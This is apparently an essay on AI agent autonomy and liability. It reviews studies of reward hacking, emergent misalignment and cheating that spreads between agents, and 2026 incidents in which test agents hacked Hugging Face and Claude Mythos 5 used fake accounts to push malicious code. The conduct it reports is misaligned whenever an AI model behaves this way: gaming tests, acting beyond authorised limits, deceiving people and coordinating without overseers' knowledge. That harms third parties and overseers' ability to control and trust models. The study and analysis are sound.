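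Gaming therefore depends on both the wording and the model, and the same wording affects some models more than others. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found a similar pattern when the temptation was money instead of a test score. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down and an environmental regulation that applied to large purchases. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. The models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent, and a model's place in this range predicted how it behaved in later experiments. Neither standard alignment tests nor the developers' accounts of their training predicted it.

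Every model also gave way under some kind of pressure, such as a manager's request to save money or news of how other agents had fared. Okamoto and colleagues found that a small, weakly enforced fine could make a rule less effective. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time with a plain command that mentioned no penalty, but only 34 percent of the time when the prompt added that a $2,400 fine was possible but unlikely. Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time in both cases. Neither reading predicts that a more complete instruction will produce worse conduct. Economists saw the same effect in a study of daycare centers, where parents arrived later after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

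### Calling the cheating acceptable

In these experiments, people changed what an agent read while it worked. Developers can also change what a model reads during training, which can affect behavior unrelated to the original task.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) builds on an experiment that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Models that learned to game coding tests during training also became worse in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared if a line in the training prompt described the gaming as acceptable.

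To check this with an openly available model, Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests and gave it hints about how to pass them dishonestly. They then measured its behavior in other situations, including one where it could use blackmail to block a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to game the tests behaved worse than models trained on a version with the loopholes closed.

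In some training runs, the prompt included the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained this way also learned to game the tests, but in other situations they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. They were rewarded for the same kind of conduct as in the runs without that line, and only the description of the conduct had changed.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same idea before the coding stage, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented gaming as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's answers came to favor gaming and continued to do so in debate. But the documents made its misalignment worse. After it learned to game the tests, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor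 the line. They suspect that the documents strengthened a link between gaming and bad behavior that the model had already learned from ordinary text.

They used one model and one set of problems, and they acknowledge that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such a line in the models the institute tested. But two other experiments found related effects in small models. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on code that cheated and added a request for cheating to each prompt. When later prompted without the request, these models cheated less than models trained on the same code with ordinary prompts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models gamed nearly every problem when the prompt included a line permitting it, and almost none once the line was removed.

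The method is also sensitive to details. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in the added line made it much less effective. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that bad conduct can return when a later prompt resembles the one from training, even if the new prompt means the opposite. They trained their models on example answers rather than by reward. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

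Neither reading predicted that a description would have this effect. Relational critics have long argued that descriptions make a machine look autonomous to people, but here the description changed the machine. The result is even harder to explain for someone who thinks that a model's tendencies come simply from the behavior its training rewards, since the rewarded behavior was the same. An apprentice locksmith and an apprentice burglar may learn to open the same doors, and the difference between them is what they think they are doing. But the effect of the description carries over to other situations. Nobody in the blackmail scenario mentions coding tests, and the models still behave differently there, so the effect has become a feature of the model.

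### Cheating that passes from agent to agent

The prediction about an agent's peers was the last to get a proper test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. Most of the agents ran the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a coding problem from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test. The instructions forbade any attempt to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

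Agents in a team could also open a record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. A program labeled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and "rejected" otherwise. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team record contains only honest work | 4% |
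| Team record contains an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Team record contains a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| New problem with an empty record, after an accepted cheat on the previous problem | 70% |
| New problem with an empty record, after an empty record on the previous problem | 32% |

The last figure is high because agents sometimes cheated without an example to follow. In the first round of one experiment, with the record still empty, 33 percent of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and had not read it. So the wording mattered here as well, even though the sentence only explained how the labels worked and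 cheating was still banned.

A teammate's accepted cheat could lead an agent to cheat by showing that cheating was allowed or by showing how to do it. Vaid separated these effects by keeping the code the same and changing the label. When Vaid added to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Permission therefore matters, but it can't be the only factor, because most agents still copied a cheat they had reason to think was unacceptable. Even without permission, an agent whose honest solutions keep failing can use an example that passes.

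Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, this time without any labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. Cheaters could not have sought each other out, as they might in a study of people, because the agents were copies of one model and could not choose their neighbors. On the second problem, however, none of 3,055 agents cheated, and Vaid does not explain why.

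Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning in the team's chat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

These results are relational in a way that Suchman's tradition did not foresee. Her studies followed engineers, nurses and passers-by, and her best-known sentence on the subject concerns a machine's relations with humans. Vaid's agents changed their behavior because of what other machines had done. Actor-network theory, which treats people and things alike, allows for this. People were involved too, including Vaid, who wrote the rule for acceptance, but nobody approved any particular cheat. Incomplete instructions are also hard to blame, because the instructions addressed this situation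 directly and the agents disregarded them.

The property view better explains what happens when the model changes. Vaid gave the same records to other models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. It did so in conditions that lead other models to cheat, so it has some property they lack. It is less certain how far its resistance would carry over to other settings. Vaid points out that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than an earlier OpenAI model did. They also showed that agents running small open models could induce cheating in stronger models, so greater capability did not protect a model.

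The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents that went there to learn good technique found fraudulent proofs. This is close to Vaid's accepted record, except that the first cheat wasn't planted; an agent discovered it.

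An agent that copies a cheat still does some of the work itself. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so each had adopted the idea and worked out how to apply it. The agents' own tendencies may matter more where they can choose what to read. Cheating also seems to have spread among OpenAI's agents in July 2026. But according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, those agents would probably not have found their shared message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. If so, the other agents may have given them ideas and a justification for something they had already begun.

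## Agents in open environments and who answers for them

The cheating that spread among OpenAI's agents in July 2026 ended in a break-in at another company. In the same month, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing took action against people who had nothing to do with the test. Reid and colleagues define an open environment as one where agents operate through public infrastructure with no central authority. Neither OpenAI nor AISI wanted its agents to deal with strangers in such an environment. Both incidents therefore bear on the prediction that agents' competence should fall sharply in unprepared settings if people's preparation had supplied most of it.

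### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, to find out what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them enough budget to run for days, and deliberately turned off the filters that block hacking. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they downloaded software through one internal store that did not keep its users apart. The benchmark's developers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the programs had, by mistake, no permitted solution.

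On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message in the store asking others for ideas. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained the answer, so they spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version did not include.

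The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. One agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and by the afternoon of July 11 about 700 agents were taking part. Of the 533 that had already been using the message board for some hours, more than 90 percent joined. OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with OpenAI's own test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wrote, "It's quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!"

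OpenAI first reported that its agents' goal was to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that learning how the scorer worked was a stronger motive. They had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. The investigators did not check the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model ran nearly all the others.

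Nobody had told the agents to organize. While it was active, one of them sent about a tenth of all work assignments, and the group developed conventions for claiming a task or vetoing a plan. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. One promised to do this, hesitated, and then concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice." Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had less to lose. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

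The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them recognized the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted the same, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. None tried to alert a person. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered doing so, one of which wrote, "We can notify? No user."

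The record is mixed on the prediction that competence collapses in unprepared settings without human support. The agents remained skilled hackers inside another company's systems, where nobody had prepared anything for them, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction. But they understood their own situation badly. Besides inventing a strict judge, some hoped that Hugging Face might be running the programs they had to attack, and found no sign of it. By July 13 the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer. Anyone at OpenAI could have corrected them about the judge in a sentence, but no one there was taking part in the conversation.

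This evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to keep to seven questions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. It had also deactivated the research model, so the investigators could not experiment on it. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that an inquiry on these terms is not independent. The terms leave more doubt about the causes of the incident than about its main events, which the investigators traced in the agents' messages and transcripts.

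### The test of Claude Mythos 5

In AISI's test, which ran from July 25 to 28, agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave them access to the real internet, as it usually did at the time, and turned off the safety filters that developers normally supply. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution. AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, explaining that it was previously "not clear that such instructions were necessary when using models with alignment training".

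Suchman would expect any instructions to leave something like this unsaid. The model did not fill the gap as a person would have.

UK AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, most of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst instance, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct a severe form of dishonesty.

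Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. That setup explains how Mythos 5 could reach a stranger, but not why it deceived one instead of reporting that it was stuck. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and stayed within the limits of the test in the other 34.

### Telling the model that the target is real

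One possible excuse for Mythos 5 is that it thought the maintainer was part of the test. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, left open how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this by replaying the evaluation in simulation. The model again frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and the reasons it gave were invalid.

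The researchers then told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks. When they asked the model separately about such situations, it often answered that an attack would harm real people, but it still frequently attacked in those situations.

The model may not have believed what the researchers told it, and it would have been right, since the replays were simulations and nobody could responsibly run the experiment with a real stranger. But disbelief alone does not explain why the model described the harm correctly when asked and overlooked it while pursuing the task. A simpler explanation is that the model was reasoning to justify something it was going to do anyway, as Suchman said people often do with plans. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad conduct seriously as evidence even when a model writes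 that everything is simulated.

The result favors the property view. In the coding experiments, stricter wording removed nearly all of GPT-5's gaming on short problems, but here a description that should have mattered more changed nothing. Which model was used also mattered. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, though they remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the good conduct depends partly on the setting and may not last outside it. Newer models do not always behave better. In September, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

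Relational critics can answer that one sentence about the target is a small change to the arrangement. The comparison does not show what would have happened if the task had been solvable or the model had been able to ask a person for help. But the small effect of this description is awkward for critics who hold that a machine seems autonomous in large part because of how people describe it.

The attribution view usually concerns the status that people give to machines, but in the replays the status that mattered was the one Mythos 5 gave to the maintainer, whom it treated as a simulated character. People do something similar when they call someone unreal or unimportant in order to mistreat them, though the victim is still real. The status one party gives another can be wrong, and here some of the evidence of the error came from the model's own answers.

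### Holding people responsible

State officials described the model as acting and still blamed OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General said in a statement that the company "unleashed" a model that "gained unauthorized access to several computer networks", and that OpenAI let this happen by mismanaging its test. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announces a subpoena over the company's lack of oversight and adequate safeguards.

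California sued OpenAI on November 16, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Foreseeability is a familiar test in negligence law. People generally have to answer for the kind of harm they should have anticipated, even if they could not have predicted exactly how it would happen.

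Wijk and colleagues report that on June 26 an agent gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store, where agents were already leaving each other messages. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage there. OpenAI paused some of its evaluations, replaced the store with a fresh copy, and approved a restart on July 7, the day before the new message board appeared. Several OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that the models had tended to set up such boards since at least May. After this, it would be difficult to argue that nobody could have expected the agents to communicate.

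An attack on an outside company goes a step further, and people who study these systems did not expect it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it "an absolutely wild incident". AISI also did not anticipate how far its own agents would go. A court could accept that the details were surprising and still find that OpenAI should have guarded against agents breaking out of the test.

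The state's argument works whichever view of autonomy is correct. If the attack came mainly from the arrangement, OpenAI made most of the arrangement. If it came mainly from a tendency of the model, OpenAI trained the model and was best placed to discover the tendency. Evidence that the agents acted for themselves would therefore not help the company much, and evidence that the company had already seen them do so would hurt it.

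The law recognizes something like the relational critics' worry that calling the machine the actor turns people into bystanders. One person's free choice can sometimes break the causal link between another person's carelessness and the harm that follows, but it usually doesn't if the point of taking care was to guard against that choice. A decorator who leaves a client's front door open may have to pay for what a thief takes, even though the thief acted. Isolation and hacking filters serve the same purpose as a locked door. One can therefore hold people responsible and still say that the agent acted.

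Unlike a thief, though, an agent cannot go to prison or repay anyone, so all the liability falls on people. OpenAI did deactivate, encrypt and restrict access to the research model. One LessWrong commenter worried that this would teach future AIs not to get caught, and another wanted to know the name of the agent that refused to join the attack, so that people could honor it. These commenters were already praising agents and considering what they would learn, much as the attribution view predicts. Nobody proposed that such responses replace a claim against the company.

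### Developers, testers and strangers

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains. The phrase "unintended actions" already combines the two ideas, because the model does something its developer did not intend and the developer pays for it. This fits the Hugging Face case well and the British case poorly:

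| Contribution | Hugging Face break-in | UK test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained the main model | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Supplied tasks with no proper solution | ExploitGym's developers | AISI |
| Turned off the filters | OpenAI | AISI |
| Determined what the agents could reach | OpenAI | AISI |

If the maintainer had suffered a loss in the British case, a rule that held only developers liable would have made Anthropic pay, although AISI ran the agents and chose to give them internet access. A rule that held only the operator liable would have ignored the training that made Mythos 5 willing to deceive. Listing every party's contribution, as the relational critique does, shows which parties could have prevented the harm and at what point, though it does not determine how to divide liability. AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access as standard and has strengthened its isolation and monitoring.

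A relational explanation can also be convenient for a company. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations during tests built by an outside evaluator. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Forkast, Anthropic described this as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident that an earlier search had missed. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that this assessment contradicted the July explanation. Companies can shift blame onto a machine by calling it an agent, but a developer can also shift blame onto the arrangement,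 especially if someone else set up part of it.

Assigning responsibility will be harder in truly open environments. In both July incidents, one organization ran all the agents and had records of what they did, so investigators knew whom to ask. Reid and colleagues warn of failures between different organizations' agents that no single organization's controls can reach. If the 1,200 agents on the message board had belonged to 1,200 customers of several AI companies, and each had contributed a small part of the attack, every customer could have truthfully said that their agent's part would have been harmless alone. Investigators would have had to trace each contribution to an agent before they could trace the agent to its owner and find the person responsible.

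### What the incidents do to the relational view

The July events look most damaging to the relational view when one asks who arranged them. Its proponents explain apparent autonomy by pointing to human labor, prepared surroundings and flattering descriptions. People at OpenAI had arranged for the agents to be separate, but the agents connected themselves. They divided up the work, recruited volunteers and kept going after recognizing that the task did not permit what they were doing. No publicist framed the result to make a machine look independent, and the company did not know about it. The agents did depend on people, including those at Hugging Face who had built the systems they broke into, but human burglars depend on other people in the same way.

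The relational view does much better on the question of where the capacity to carry out the attack lay. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents sacrificed their own tasks to gather information. The capacity belonged to the agents, their messages and the shared store together. Human choices also shaped every stage. Agents looked for another way because their tasks were impossible, found each other through the store, and could proceed because there were no filters. The imaginary judge also came from a paper written by people. Lee, Bu and colleagues would still resist calling the result a purely human product. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), they say that trading programs which rigidly carry out their owners' strategies form a society of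 the firms, and that a society of agents requires decisions to happen mainly in the agents. The agents on the message board largely met this requirement.

Suchman's broader claim, that a capacity for action can come from a configuration, therefore fits the incidents better than the narrower claim that people supply whatever looks like autonomy. The agents built much of this configuration themselves. A relational critic can accept that without giving up the method, since actor-network theorists have always been willing to count things as participants. But it is harder for the critic to accept it and still maintain that the machines contributed no direction of their own.

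An experiment could show how much direction the agents contributed. Researchers would run the research model on tasks that all had solutions, then on the original mixture of solvable and impossible tasks with a person available to answer questions, and finally replace it with other models in the same setup. If the message boards appeared only when tasks were impossible, the arrangement would deserve most of the blame, but if they appeared under every condition, that would point to the model. Only OpenAI has the model and the records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate serious incidents for both the agents' "motives" and the training and deployment conditions that produced them. A court would also learn from such an inquiry whether the company had reason to expect what happened.
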